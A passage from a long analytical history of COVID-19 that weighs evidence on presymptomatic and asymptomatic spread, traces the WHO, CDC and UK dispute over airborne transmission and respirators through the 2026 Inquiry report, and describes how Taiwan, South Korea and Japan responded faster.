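The 11 of 13 at the Munich meeting and the 59% on the ship do not belong in the table because, unlike the other figures, they do not estimate spread by people without symptoms. The first is the risk to the people at one event, and the second is a share of infections, with no information about who passed the virus on.

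### People who never develop symptoms

The sceptics were partly right about people who never fall ill. In the carnival outbreak, none of the 22 tested non-household contacts of asymptomatic patients caught the virus, compared with 15 of 72 contacts who had met a patient only before symptoms began. With only 22 contacts, a true risk as high as 13% would still produce no infections about one time in twenty. But a larger study from Pakistan-administered Kashmir, *Transmission frequency of COVID-19 through pre-symptomatic and asymptomatic patients in AJK*, found a similar difference. It followed 7,168 contacts of 201 patients and traced 63 infections to the 155 presymptomatic patients and only one to the 46 asymptomatic patients.

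The difference has a plausible biological explanation. *Dynamics of Viral Shedding and Symptoms* reports that asymptomatic patients started with similar amounts of virus to others but shed live virus for a shorter time. Asymptomatic patients also cough and sneeze less. Mugglestone, Ratnaraja and colleagues (2022) reviewed first-wave studies for British professional bodies in *Presymptomatic, asymptomatic and post-symptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2*. They called presymptomatic transmission "confirmed" and asymptomatic transmission only "probable", and thought people with symptoms were likely to pose the greater risk.

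The cruise ship model seems to conflict with this, but its range is wide, from 20% to 85%, because the data could not show how infectious asymptomatic people were.

In Johansson and colleagues' baseline model, 59% of transmission comes from people without symptoms. If people who never develop symptoms infected nobody, that share would fall to 46% (0.35/0.76). With an R0 of 2.5, each patient would still infect 1.15 others on average before falling ill, so isolating people once they had symptoms would not be enough to stop the epidemic. The sceptics' best evidence therefore does not justify relying on symptoms.

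### What health agencies said

Many of these studies, including the Beijing results, which appeared in August, were published too late to inform decisions made in February and March. The table therefore lists official positions next to the evidence then available to officials.

| Date in 2020 | New evidence | Official positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 to 28 January | First Munich patients test positive | UK advisers see limited evidence of symptomless spread |
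| 30 January to 5 February | Munich letter and the dispute over it | WHO accepts that patients might transmit before symptoms but calls people with symptoms the main drivers. CDC knows of reports but has found no evidence itself |
| Mid-February | Genetic link between the two Munich canteen patients | WHO and ECDC leave it out of their regular reports |
| 21 February | | China extends contact tracing to two days before symptoms |
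| Early March | *Diamond Princess* count, first estimates of 44% and up to 50% | WHO continues to describe symptomless spread as rare |
| End of March | Nursing-home results | CDC's director warns that up to 25% of infected people may have no symptoms |
| 1 to 3 April | Singapore clusters | CDC recommends face coverings for the public |
| 8 to 9 June | Full Munich reconstruction already published | WHO calls asymptomatic transmission "very rare", then clarifies |

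In Britain, the advisers' early statements were cautious. On 27 January Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said that he could not rule out that people without symptoms were infectious, but that there was no evidence of this in Germany. The Herald reports that he later told Hancock, the health secretary, of credible evidence from Germany. According to a January assessment quoted in The Independent's *Coronavirus*, the data were "not adequate to provide evidence for major asymptomatic/subclinical transmission". The data were also inadequate to show that such transmission was minor.

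Officials still had to assume something in the meantime. The Independent reported that Hancock told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that symptomless spread should have been the "baseline assumption", but that Public Health England, the agency responsible for outbreaks, was "adamant" that it did not happen. Hancock was defending his record as a minister, but his account is consistent with Rothe's recollection that people who knew far more about coronaviruses than she did were "absolutely sure". The influenza planners had assumed substantial symptomless spread, so the confidence must have come from treating the new virus as another SARS.

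Public Health England's own scientists understood how much depended on whether people without symptoms could spread the virus. *Are asymptomatic people with COVID-19 infectious?* (Singanayagam and Zambon, 2020), which was in its ninth version by 2 April, starts from the same relationship between R0 and theta as Fraser and colleagues' formula.

European officials also told the *New York Times* that they held back because the evidence was arriving piecemeal and they thought a false alarm would do serious harm. Agoritsa Baka, a senior EU doctor, said in hindsight that agencies should have admitted that people without symptoms were spreading the virus and that they did not know how common this was. But that would have meant telling governments that their measures might not be enough, at a time when most could not test widely. Staying silent for that reason would not be naivety, because the agencies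 would have recognised the danger.

### CDC and face coverings

In February CDC did not recommend masks for healthy people. On 29 February the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying them, saying that masks did not protect the public and that health workers needed them. On 3 April CDC reversed its advice and recommended cloth face coverings in public places where people could not easily keep apart.

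The review by Furukawa and colleagues, which covers studies published up to 2 April, supported this change, though it examines who can transmit the virus and does not assess how well masks work. If people who feel well can spread the virus, giving masks to the sick and telling them to stay at home is not enough. Nobody knows who else is infectious, so the advice has to apply to everyone. Recommending cloth coverings also left medical masks for hospitals. How well any mask stops aerosols was a separate dispute.

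Furukawa and colleagues acknowledged that every study they cited had limitations, and relied on the agreement between contact tracing, laboratory results and models. Some of that evidence was new, including the nursing-home and Singapore results, but the Munich transmissions had been published in January. CDC could have issued the same advice earlier as a precaution, though it would have had less evidence and hospitals were desperate for masks.

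### WHO's "very rare" remark

On 8 June Maria Van Kerkhove, WHO's technical lead on the coronavirus, said at a press briefing that asymptomatic transmission was "very rare". Many people took this to mean they had little to fear from anyone who seemed well. WHO had begun to recommend fabric masks for the public only three days earlier, and the remark seemed to undermine that advice. The next day WHO called the remark a miscommunication. Van Kerkhove had been referring to a small number of studies in which countries traced the contacts of people who never developed symptoms.

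Later research largely supports the remark in that narrow sense. But the distinction between asymptomatic and presymptomatic people is useful mainly to researchers who follow patients for weeks, and it doesn't help someone decide whether to wear a mask on a bus.

### Changes to tracing, testing and care homes

Once health agencies accepted symptomless spread, contact tracers had to look further back. Until 21 February, China counted people as contacts only if they had met a patient after symptoms began or after a positive test. Of the 15 clearly presymptomatic infections in Beijing, tracers found only five, and the other ten patients came forward themselves. The new rule added the two days before symptoms began, and other countries later adopted similar windows. Zhang and colleagues thought two days was still too short, because in two clusters the contact had taken place five days before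 symptoms.

Tracers also had to work faster. In the carnival outbreak the median serial interval was three days, so contacts could be infectious before the health service reached them. Bender and colleagues recommended quarantining close contacts immediately, whether or not they had symptoms. DW's *Coronavirus study recalls Germany's 'Patient Zero'* (2020) reports that in May researchers in Cologne called for contact-tracing apps for the same reason. Johansson and colleagues recommended testing people who felt well if they had been exposed or worked in places such as care homes, where they could infect many others.

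English care homes did not get the equivalent advice in time. In March 2020 the government told hospitals to discharge patients quickly, and in April it issued guidance on admitting them to care homes. About 20,000 care-home residents in England died of COVID-19 in the first wave. In *R (Gardner and Harris) v Secretary of State* (2022), the High Court ruled that both policies were unlawful. According to 11KBW, a barristers' chambers involved in the case, the judges found that Hancock had failed to take into account the risk to residents from asymptomatic transmission. This is hard to reconcile with his evidence that he had pressed officials about such transmission like a "broken record". Ruck Keene explains in *Discharging patients into care homes at the start of the pandemic* that the policies were irrational because they did not advise homes to keep new residents without symptoms apart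 from the others for 14 days, where practicable, unless they had tested negative. The judges did not require the government to have known how common asymptomatic transmission was.

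## The dispute over airborne spread, 2020 to 2026

By June 2020 WHO and CDC accepted that people could pass on the virus before they felt ill, but they still taught that it travelled mainly in large droplets and on contaminated surfaces. WHO took until December 2021 to describe it plainly as airborne, and the argument over hospital guidance in Britain continued into 2026.

Much of the dispute concerned respirators, masks that seal to the face and filter the air the wearer inhales. The British type is the FFP3, and its usual North American counterpart is the N95.

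### The warnings of early 2020

On 11 February 2020 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told a press conference that the new coronavirus was airborne. He soon apologised for using "the military word" and said he had meant spread by droplets or respiratory transmission. Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021), in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, trace the phrase to WHO's work on biological weapons. Weapons advisers treat an unknown respiratory pathogen as airborne until firm evidence shows otherwise, whereas hospitals presume the opposite.

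A few days earlier, on 7 February, the aerosol scientist Junji Cao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had told Lidia Morawska, a specialist in airborne particles in Brisbane, that authorities might be overlooking airborne spread. *Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Airborne Transmission* (Morawska, Bahnfleth and colleagues, 2023) describes what followed. It is the campaigners' own account, but it quotes the letters they received. Cao and Morawska offered a commentary to two leading journals, without success. One editor replied on 1 April that authorities and scientists already acknowledged that long-distance airborne transmission was possible.

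On 28 March, four days before that reply, WHO had posted a "fact check" on Twitter: "COVID-19 is NOT airborne." It made an exception only for aerosol-generating procedures, as many specialists had for SARS, and called other claims of airborne spread misinformation.

Morawska gathered 35 other experts and sent WHO a petition on 1 April. Two days later the group spoke to WHO staff and outside advisers in a call that the petitioners found hostile. WHO replied in writing on 16 April that airborne transmission was "predominantly opportunistic and mainly limited to aerosol generating procedures". When the group protested, a WHO official said they had misunderstood, because WHO's guidance had covered airborne spread during such procedures since its first version on 10 January.

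The group then rewrote the petition as an open letter, and two more journals rejected it. In June, a reviewer for the second journal argued that the virus probably spread by contact, and perhaps by large droplets, because cases were falling in many countries that had taken no measures against airborne spread over several metres. This argument repeats Langmuir's mistake about the army barracks, since keeping people apart also reduces airborne infection.

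*Clinical Infectious Diseases* published the letter on 6 July. *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation* reports that 239 scientists in 32 countries supported it. WHO acknowledged "evidence emerging" the next day. Its revised brief of 9 July listed airborne transmission among the possible routes, but defined it as spread over long distances and long periods, and said nobody had demonstrated such spread from coughing, talking or singing. British Columbia's chief health officer called the letter "a little bit of a tempest in a teapot". In one part of that province, school officials had classroom windows screwed shut after teachers opened them for fresh air.

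### What WHO and CDC conceded, and when

The table combines the chronologies of Jimenez and colleagues, Morawska and colleagues and Greenhalgh and colleagues.

| Date | Agency | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 March 2020 | WHO | The virus is not airborne, except during certain medical procedures |
| 9 July 2020 | WHO | Airborne spread is possible, but unproven outside those procedures |
| September 2020 | CDC | Posts a page accepting airborne spread and withdraws it three days later |
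| October 2020 | CDC | Most infections spread through close contact, "not airborne transmission" |
| November 2020 | WHO | Promotes ventilation without explaining the change |
| 1 March 2021 | WHO | Publishes a detailed guide to indoor ventilation |
| 30 April 2021 | WHO | Aerosols are an important route, though the word "airborne" does not appear |
| 7 May 2021 | CDC | Inhaling aerosols is an important route |
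| 23 December 2021 | WHO | Airborne spread matters at both short and long range |

Neither agency publicized these changes with a press conference or a major campaign. Around the time of the April 2021 revision, a senior WHO official told an interviewer that the agency promoted ventilation because the virus could be airborne, but avoided using the word "airborne". The omission probably did harm. A café owner who has heard for a year that the virus lands on tables, and is then advised to open a window without being told why, may well go on wiping tables.

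In October 2020, CDC contrasted "close contact" with "airborne transmission" as if they were alternatives, although exhaled aerosol is most concentrated near the mouth. The wording shows how much official statements still relied on the old inference that close-range spread meant droplets rather than aerosol.

Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist, said on leaving the agency in November 2022 that it should have called the virus airborne much earlier, based on the evidence it had. The infectious disease news service CIDRAP reports that she called the delay her biggest regret. Morawska and colleagues concede that nobody can calculate how many lives an earlier statement would have saved. Their more modest and more convincing argument is that the timing mattered because governments designed their measures and people formed their habits in the spring of 2020, when the official advice was to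 clean hands and surfaces.

### The Skagit Valley choir

Both sides relied on a few well-investigated outbreaks. In March 2020, 61 members of a choir in Skagit County, Washington, practised together for two and a half hours, and one of them had symptoms. Hamner, Dubbel and colleagues (2020) counted 32 confirmed and 20 probable infections among the other 60, or between 53% and 87% of them, in *High SARS-CoV-2 Attack Rate Following Exposure at a Choir Practice*.

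According to *Transmission of Respiratory Viral Diseases to Health Care Workers*, a later review, CDC concluded that the choir practice had offered many opportunities for infection by droplets or shared objects, and that singing had added to them. A separate group of modellers disagreed, finding that too few singers had been within droplet range of the first patient, or had touched the same objects, to account for so many infections. Assuming airborne spread instead, they calculated that the patient gave off about 970 quanta an hour.

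A quantum is a unit of infectious dose. If people in a room inhale n quanta each on average, the model predicts that a share

1 − e^(−n)

of them will catch the disease, so one quantum each infects 63%. For the choir, the confirmed cases alone imply an average dose of 0.76 quanta, and all the cases together imply 2.0. If a shorter practice or more fresh air had halved the larger dose, about 38 people would have caught the virus instead of 52.

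The modellers had to assume airborne spread to calculate the figure of 970, so the figure is not evidence of it. *Finding the infectious dose for COVID-19 by applying an airborne-transmission model* suggests repeating the calculation for very different events to see whether the emission rates agree. Agreement would support the airborne explanation, but disagreement would settle little because some patients may emit far more virus than others.

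The best evidence from Skagit is therefore the small number of close contacts, which investigators had to reconstruct afterwards. Sceptics could also reply that singing expels droplets. Greenhalgh's *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* counters that speaking and singing produce few droplets but a great many aerosols.

Two choirs in Berlin provided a better test because they could be compared. *Analysis of two choir outbreaks acting in concert* reported that 58 of 65 singers in the first choir became cases (89%), but only 10 of 42 in the second (24%). Genetic sequencing confirmed that each choir had a single strain, and both original patients were presymptomatic. The researchers found that selected members emitted seven times as many particles when singing as when talking. They estimated that the concentration of particles was about eight times higher in the first choir's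 room, which was smaller. The first choir also spent at least half an hour longer together.

From these differences they estimated the chance of infection at long range as 90% in the first choir and 16% in the second. These estimates are close to the shares of singers who caught the virus, and infection at close range could account for the rest of the second choir's cases. The estimates depend on assumptions about how much virus the particles carried. But an explanation based on droplets would also have to account for the much higher infection rate in the first choir, and the size of the room and the length of the rehearsal would not obviously do so.

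### The restaurant in Guangzhou

On 24 January 2020 a family that had just arrived from Wuhan ate lunch in a restaurant in Guangzhou, southern China. One of them was infected, and nine other people from three families at neighbouring tables later tested positive. Lu, Gu and colleagues (2020) investigated for the local health authorities and concluded in *COVID-19 Outbreak Associated with Air Conditioning in Restaurant, Guangzhou, China, 2020* that the air conditioning had carried droplets between the tables. They recommended more space between tables and better ventilation.

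*Environmental factors involved in SARS-CoV-2 transmission* gives the count for each table.

| Table | Infected |
| --- | --- |
| The first patient's own table | 5 of 10, including the patient |
| Next table downwind | 3 of 4 |
| Next table upwind | 2 of 7 |
| Other diners, and the staff | None |

Raymond Tellier's review, also called *COVID-19*, describes how a second team used smoke tracers and computer simulations to study the airflow. The exhaust fans were off, and the air conditioners recirculated air around these three tables. Each person received at most about one litre of fresh air per second. All the cases were inside that loop of air, at distances of up to 4.6 metres. Security footage of the meal showed no close contact or shared objects that could explain the infections.

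In a letter to the journal, Rule (2020) objected that diners move about, touch surfaces and meet in the toilets, and that Lu's team had not ruled out transmission in these ways. Lu and Yang (2020) defended their account of where the air conditioner's vents were. The video evidence is a stronger answer to Rule, at least for what happened in view of the cameras.

Some of the ten probably caught the virus from relatives after the meal, so as few as one person at each neighbouring table may have been infected in the restaurant. But those tables are very unlikely to have had separate sources of infection, because the city had recorded only 322 cases among 13 million people, about one in 40,000. Even if the true number was ten times higher, the chance that any given diner had brought the virus independently was about one in 4,000.

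Lu's team wrote of droplets, but physicists would call a particle an aerosol if an air current carries it several metres across a room. The two teams therefore disagreed more about terminology than about what happened. Under the older terms, an outbreak could count as droplet transmission even when stale air caused it.

Researchers studied these events because so many people fell ill, so the events can't be used to estimate how often the virus crosses a room in ordinary life. They also can't show whether someone sitting beside a patient is more likely to catch the virus from aerosol or from spray, since both are present at that distance. A systematic review commissioned by WHO and released in March 2021 concluded that published investigations of suspected airborne clusters could not exclude droplets and surfaces, although nobody asked investigators who blamed droplets to exclude aerosols.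 The review's conclusion is fair for Skagit but less so for Guangzhou.

### The case against airborne spread

*Risk of SARS-CoV-2 transmission by aerosols, the rational use of masks* sets out the epidemiological argument against airborne spread. Measles, the classic airborne disease, has an R0 of about 18, while early estimates for SARS-CoV-2 were about 2. Among people who lived with a patient, only 10.5% caught the virus in an American study and 14.9% in Shenzhen. One might expect far more if the virus filled the air of a home.

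The comparison with measles holds only if airborne diseases are always extremely contagious, and tuberculosis is not. R0 also depends on how much virus people emit and how much it takes to infect someone. In August 2021 CDC judged the delta variant to be nearly as transmissible as chickenpox, which everyone accepts as airborne. No one suggested that the virus had changed its route when it became more contagious. According to Wang et al., aerosols infect people at both short and long range, so a moderately infectious airborne virus would mostly infect people who spend time near each other, as this one did.

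Low household infection rates are compatible with airborne spread if patients differ greatly in how infectious they are. Suppose one patient in ten infects 80% of their household and the other nine infect 5%. The average is then 12.5%, within the range of the two studies, yet a few patients could still infect most of a choir. Droplet spread does not explain the low household rates any better, since people who live together also talk face to face and share door handles.

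Another objection was that researchers often failed to find infectious virus in the air of patients' rooms. A few weeks after the July letter, members of WHO's expert group on infection control published a paper arguing that the evidence did "not support significant airborne transmission". According to Greenhalgh and colleagues, the paper's evidence for the droplet route was one family cluster, one hospital patient whose air samples were negative, and one flight on which nobody caught the virus. Critics replied in the same journal that the paper left out several studies that had found live virus in air, and that it treated a lack of evidence for airborne spread as evidence against it.

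Virus is difficult to grow from air samples, and a tuberculosis experiment in the 1960s shows why a negative result can be weak evidence against airborne spread. About three of 150 guinea pigs breathing air from a ward caught the disease each month, so a single animal would have had to breathe that air for roughly 50 months on average before catching it. A sampler that ran for a few hours would probably have caught nothing, although tuberculosis spreads only through the air. Greenhalgh adds in *Miasmas* that almost everyone who tried to grow SARS-CoV-2 from surfaces also failed. If negative cultures were grounds for rejecting airborne spread, they would also be grounds for rejecting surface transmission.

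### Do respirators protect hospital staff?

The sceptics' strongest argument was about respirators rather than how the virus spread. Susan Hopkins, chief medical adviser at the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that FFP3 respirators gave a high degree of protection in laboratories, but that there was only weak evidence that they did better than surgical masks on wards. The BBC's *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told* reports that she also described harms, including facial ulcers, difficulty breathing and dehydration. Her view is compatible with airborne spread, because a respirator may not help much if it fits badly or is taken off at lunch.

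Observational evidence, by contrast, favours FFP3 respirators. When Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge gave them to staff on its COVID-19 wards, the infections staff caught there fell by up to 100%, according to Brierley (2021). This was one hospital, and vaccination and community infection levels were changing over the same winter.

A randomised trial would be more reliable, but the effect would be hard to detect because staff also catch the virus at home, on buses and in break rooms. If 40% of their infections came from patients and respirators prevented half of those, total infections would fall by only a fifth, for example from 10% of staff to 8%. A trial would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. It would need more if it assigned whole hospitals to one mask or the other, as in a trial that UKHSA described in evidence to the UK Covid-19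 Inquiry (2024). An inconclusive result from a smaller trial would therefore be weak evidence about whether respirators work and no evidence about how the virus spreads.

A labour tribunal in Quebec had to decide what employers should do in the meantime. In June 2020 the province's director of public health had barred health workers from using N95s outside a few designated procedures, and the nurses' union took the matter to the tribunal. By then more than 17,000 health workers had caught the virus, and the health minister later confirmed that there were enough N95s. In March 2021 the judge ruled for the nurses and criticised an expert from the public health institute for using fallacies. A group of 109 health professionals, mostly doctors and nurses in infectious diseases, replied that the precautionary principle "must be based on science and not obscure it", and asked for an estimate of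 how many respirators it would take to prevent one infection.

Their request was reasonable but could not decide the question by itself. When the evidence is weak in both directions, requiring staff to work without respirators until someone proves a benefit is also a choice, and the staff bear the risk if it is wrong.

Experts still disagree about how much close-range transmission happens by each route, and about how much respirators add in practice. Beggs wrote in August 2024 that the physical evidence for inhalation as the dominant route was overwhelming, and that WHO now accepted it as probably dominant. But he said many infection control professionals still believed in droplet transmission. The March 2020 position, that the virus is not airborne outside special procedures, is now much harder to defend.

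### The rules for British hospitals

For the first two months, while Britain had few known cases, its health services used existing procedures for high-consequence infectious diseases, according to a later UK government review. From April 2020 a committee, the UK Infection Prevention and Control (IPC) Cell, drew up the national guidance. Its members came from the NHS, government departments and health agencies, including Public Health England. The health department, NHS England and the public health agencies of the four nations issued this guidance jointly, according to a paper in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence (2024).

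Under this guidance, most staff wore surgical masks. Staff in intensive care and those carrying out procedures officially listed as aerosol-generating wore FFP3 respirators. A senior doctor inserting a breathing tube therefore had a respirator, but a nurse who spent hours beside coughing patients in a poorly ventilated bay usually did not. Coughing was not on the list, although the aerosol it produces was the main reason for concern about those patients.

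In late 2020 the Cabinet Office gave the public a different message, releasing public health videos that indicated aerosol transmission while most hospital staff still wore surgical masks. The Covid-19 Airborne Transmission Alliance (CATA), a coalition of health workers' organisations, recalls the videos in its final letter to members (CATA, 2026). Barry Jones, the doctor who led CATA, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in September 2024 that those who challenged the official position were "rebuffed" throughout the pandemic.

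The IPC Cell relied for its evidence on a rapid literature review by ARHAI, a state body for healthcare-associated infection. Greenhalgh and colleagues report that the review's eleventh version, like the ten before it, found large droplets at short range to be the main route of transmission and "no clear evidence" of airborne spread outside the listed procedures. In February 2021 the Royal College of Nursing and 18 other organisations wrote to the prime minister asking for better ventilation and wider use of respirators. An independent assessment for the college called the review flawed and outdated. The twelfth version, a few weeks later, made the same claims.

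Campaigners had also persuaded the chief medical officers to set up a panel on aerosol-generating procedures. It found no reason to change the list of these procedures. A minister said in an answer on Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, that recommendations about protective equipment were outside the panel's scope. The panel therefore could not review the rule the campaigners objected to, which tied respirators to the list.

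Minutes of a meeting on 22 December 2020, as the more contagious alpha variant was spreading, show that members of the IPC Cell disagreed among themselves. Colin Brown of Public Health England said that "our understanding of aerosol transmission has changed" and advised a precautionary move to FFP3s in all healthcare settings until there was more evidence. The wider group decided against it, but from that date its members knew the argument for changing the guidance.

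As the omicron variant arrived, the UK IPC Cell (2021) reviewed its guidance again and on 8 December 2021 judged it still "fit for purpose". WHO adopted the word "airborne" two weeks later. On 7 January 2022 Jenny Harries, by then head of UKHSA, chaired a meeting of the agencies involved. The minutes record that they agreed existing guidance already allowed appropriate use of FFP3s. The advice nevertheless changed that month, and hospitals were to make FFP3s available to all relevant staff on the basis of a risk assessment.

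Responsibility for the long delay is hard to assign. In closing remarks to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in November 2024, NHS England defended its structures as offering clear accountability, but acknowledged evidence that roles in decisions about the IPC Cell were unclear because UKHSA and the national infection control leads all had a stake. CATA (2025) argued that worries about the supply and fitting of respirators had also been allowed to affect judgements about how the virus spread.

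### The Inquiry's findings in 2026

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its Module 3 report, on healthcare, on 19 March 2026. The *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary* calls the initial guidance flawed because it assumed the virus spread by contact, "failing properly to consider" how far it also spread through the air. In her statement on the report, the chair, Hallett, writes of "fundamental flaws" that put patients and health workers at risk.

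The full report also criticises the later response. Saunders Law's *Predictable Harms, Preventable Failures*, by solicitors who represented CATA and another group at the Inquiry, quotes the report's finding that officials took "insufficient steps" to adapt the guidance as knowledge of airborne spread grew. It adds that they put too little emphasis on ventilation, although portable filters were fairly cheap. The finding about adapting the guidance is more serious than the one about the initial guidance, because by 2021 officials could no longer say, as they could in March 2020, that the evidence was new.

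The report also found that women and staff from ethnic minorities were generally less likely than white men to find an FFP3 that passed a fit test. Giving everyone respirators in 2020 would therefore have required a wider range of masks as well as more of them. The three recommendations on infection control cover visiting rules, fit testing and a better-constituted IPC body, which would have to allow for every plausible route of transmission at the start of a pandemic.

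CATA welcomed the report as a vindication, and reads it as finding that aerosols were the dominant route and that hospitals should discard the list of procedures. The Inquiry is more cautious in its own summary, saying only that the virus "also" spread through the air. The campaigners did not get what they wanted on respirators. In a statement BOHS published as *COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn*, they object to the Inquiry's call for more research, which they say denies staff protection that the law already requires. The Inquiry accepted much of the aerosol scientists' case about transmission but left Hopkins's question about respirators open.

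### New terms and old manuals

WHO had tried to end the argument over terminology in April 2024. A group of experts it convened proposed the term "pathogens that transmit through the air", which covers two routes. Airborne transmission, or inhalation, involves particles that people breathe in at any distance, while direct deposition involves particles that land on the mouth, nose or eyes. These definitions drop the old assumption that infection at close range must come from droplets.

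However, the group did not assign any pathogens to the two routes, saying that this needed more research. Beggs welcomed the attempt but found the umbrella term too broad, because it covers particles that behave very differently. A hospital manager who learns that a virus "transmits through the air" still doesn't know whether to buy respirators.

British manuals have changed less. In August 2024 Beggs found that England's national infection control manual gave the route for SARS-CoV-2 as "droplet/aerosol". The following February, CATA (2025) complained that the manual still listed surgical masks as respiratory protective equipment, which they are not. In December 2024 CATA and others had asked Hallett to recommend an urgent review before the full report. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry refused because experts were not unanimous about transmission and agreed even less about FFP3s.

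In April 2026, after the report came out, CATA repeated that the manuals of all four nations still tied respirator use to the list of procedures. In June the Greater Manchester Hazards Centre (2026), a workplace safety group, called on the government to formally recognise COVID-19 as airborne and revise all infection control guidance to match. As of August 2026, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* page listed no response from any of the four governments.

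## Places that adapted faster

Some governments avoided most of the deaths that Britain and the United States suffered in 2020, although they had much the same early information. Taiwan quarantined travellers, South Korea tested widely, Japan looked for the settings where people caught the virus, and New Zealand locked down to eliminate it.

### Taiwan acts on a possibility

On 31 December 2019 doctors at Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control learned of seven cases of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. *Lessons learned from Taiwan’s response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hsieh, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) credits a health officer who spotted the news on social media. The agency emailed WHO the same day. It also tightened border checks because it assumed the disease might spread between people, according to *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19* (Su and Han, 2020). Two weeks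 later WHO was still reporting no clear evidence that it did.

The checks were conventional. Officials boarded direct flights from Wuhan and looked for fever and signs of pneumonia, which would have missed most infected passengers. Government advisers met on 2 January for what was billed as influenza preparation. Hospital staff had to wear N95 respirators for invasive procedures such as inserting a breathing tube, much like the rule that British campaigners later fought. Taiwan's officials don't seem to have understood the virus better than anyone else in those first days, but they acted earlier and soon added measures that did not rely on symptoms.

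*Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020) lists the measures by date up to late February. The table gives a selection, and the last row comes from Su and Han.

| Date in 2020 | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| 20 January | A command centre opens to coordinate ministries, the day before the first confirmed case |
| 24 January | The government bans exports of surgical masks |
| 27 January | Officials add patients' recent travel to the national health insurance database |
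| 29 January | Officials begin monitoring quarantined people through their phones |
| 6 February | Mask rationing begins, at two a week per person |
| 12 February | Laboratories retest patients with severe flu-like illness who had tested negative for influenza |
| 16 February | Surveillance extends to pneumonia that has not improved after three days of antibiotics, and to health workers with pneumonia |
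| 19 March | All arrivals from abroad must quarantine for 14 days |

The two mid-February measures were meant to find local spread among people with no link to China, while American and British rules still tied testing to travel. The 16 February rule would probably have brought the patient in Codogno, whose pneumonia kept getting worse, to officials' attention.

By 28 April, Taiwan had confirmed 429 cases, 343 of them imported, and six deaths. It had been expected to have the second-highest number of cases in the world because of its closeness to China and the number of flights between them, according to the same article on Taiwan's response. Taiwan kept cases low with fairly little testing, relying heavily on quarantine instead. Its laboratories could handle about 3,900 samples a day that spring and had tested about 67,000 by 9 May.

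From the second week of March, officials in Vietnam tested everyone in quarantine, which let them find infections in people without symptoms. *The Natural History and Transmission Potential of Asymptomatic Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (Chau, Lam and colleagues, 2020) reports that Ho Chi Minh City tested about 14,000 quarantined people in under four weeks and found 49 infections, out of 51 in the whole city. Of the 30 infected people who joined the study, 13 never had symptoms, so isolating only the sick would have missed them.

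### South Korea's test approvals

South Korea's advantage in testing came from a failure in 2015, when MERS spread through its hospitals. There was no approved test, so private laboratories had to use products sold only for research, and officials lost time working out which were reliable. Afterwards the government created an emergency procedure for approving tests. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025), written by staff of the national disease-control agency, describes how the agency used the procedure in 2020.

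The agency decided to bring in private laboratories when the country had four confirmed patients. It called for applications from manufacturers on 28 January and published its own testing method the next day for them to copy. The regulator approved the first test on 4 February. Three days later, 47 medical institutions had passed proficiency checks and begun testing, and national capacity rose from 2,000 people a day to 20,000. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* adds that officials had invited about 20 companies to an early meeting, and that more than 100 laboratories cross-checked the first kits.

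South Korea soon needed the capacity. On 18 February it reported its 31st case, a patient linked to the Shincheonji church in Daegu, and two days later it began testing about 9,000 church members.

The United States also had an emergency approval procedure, and it was older than South Korea's. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* explains that the American law also covers drugs and vaccines, whereas the South Korean rules cover only medical devices such as test kits. But South Korean officials used their procedure to recruit manufacturers before they needed many tests, while American laboratories with working tests waited for permission to use them.

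Practice also helped. South Korea first used the procedure in 2016 for Zika, a virus spread mainly by mosquitoes, and took about 60 days to get private laboratories testing. In 2020 it took 10 days. Park and colleagues point out that tests for both viruses use PCR, which copies genetic material until there is enough to detect. Starting tests for a pathogen that needed another method would have taken longer. Still, South Korea could prepare this way without guessing which virus would come next.

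### Why most patients infecting nobody was useful

Japan's advisers noticed how unevenly people passed the virus on. *Japan's cluster-based approach*, published by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare in May 2020, says that about 80% of confirmed patients infected nobody, however ill they were, whereas many people with influenza infect others. The advisers had made this public on 2 March. The true share was probably lower, because tracers miss infections, but missed infections can't explain the few patients who each infected a large group.

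Suppose 100 patients infect 250 people, so that R is 2.5. Eighty infect nobody, ten infect 5 people each, and ten infect 20 each. The last ten cause 200 of the 250 infections. If those ten had infected nobody, R would have been 0.5, and if they had infected 5 people each, it would have been 1. A government could therefore halt the epidemic by preventing a few kinds of gathering, without keeping everyone at home. This would not work if each patient infected two or three people.

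The same example shows why Japan traced infections backwards. Most countries traced forwards, from a patient to the people that patient might have infected. Japanese health centres also looked for the place where patients had caught the virus, partly using methods they had developed for tuberculosis. In the example, 10% of patients infect 20 people each and cause 200 of the 250 new infections, so there is an 80% chance that a newly infected person caught the virus from one of them. Tracing back one step therefore usually leads to a cluster with 19 other infected people.

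Investigators could then compare the places where clusters had formed. *COVID-19 in Japan, January–March 2020* (Imai, Gaythorpe and colleagues, 2022) cites a rapid early analysis of clusters in gyms, restaurants, hospitals and music venues, which estimated that the odds of transmission were 19 times higher in closed environments than in well-ventilated ones. This suggests that the virus spread through shared air, since a person who infects 20 others in an evening is unlikely to have coughed directly on each of them.

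That inference was reasonable but not conclusive, because people in closed rooms also sit closer together and touch the same objects, and some patients may emit much more virus than others. But Japan's advice would help whether droplets or aerosols carried the virus. It told people to avoid the "three Cs": closed rooms with little fresh air, crowds, and close contact such as face-to-face conversation.

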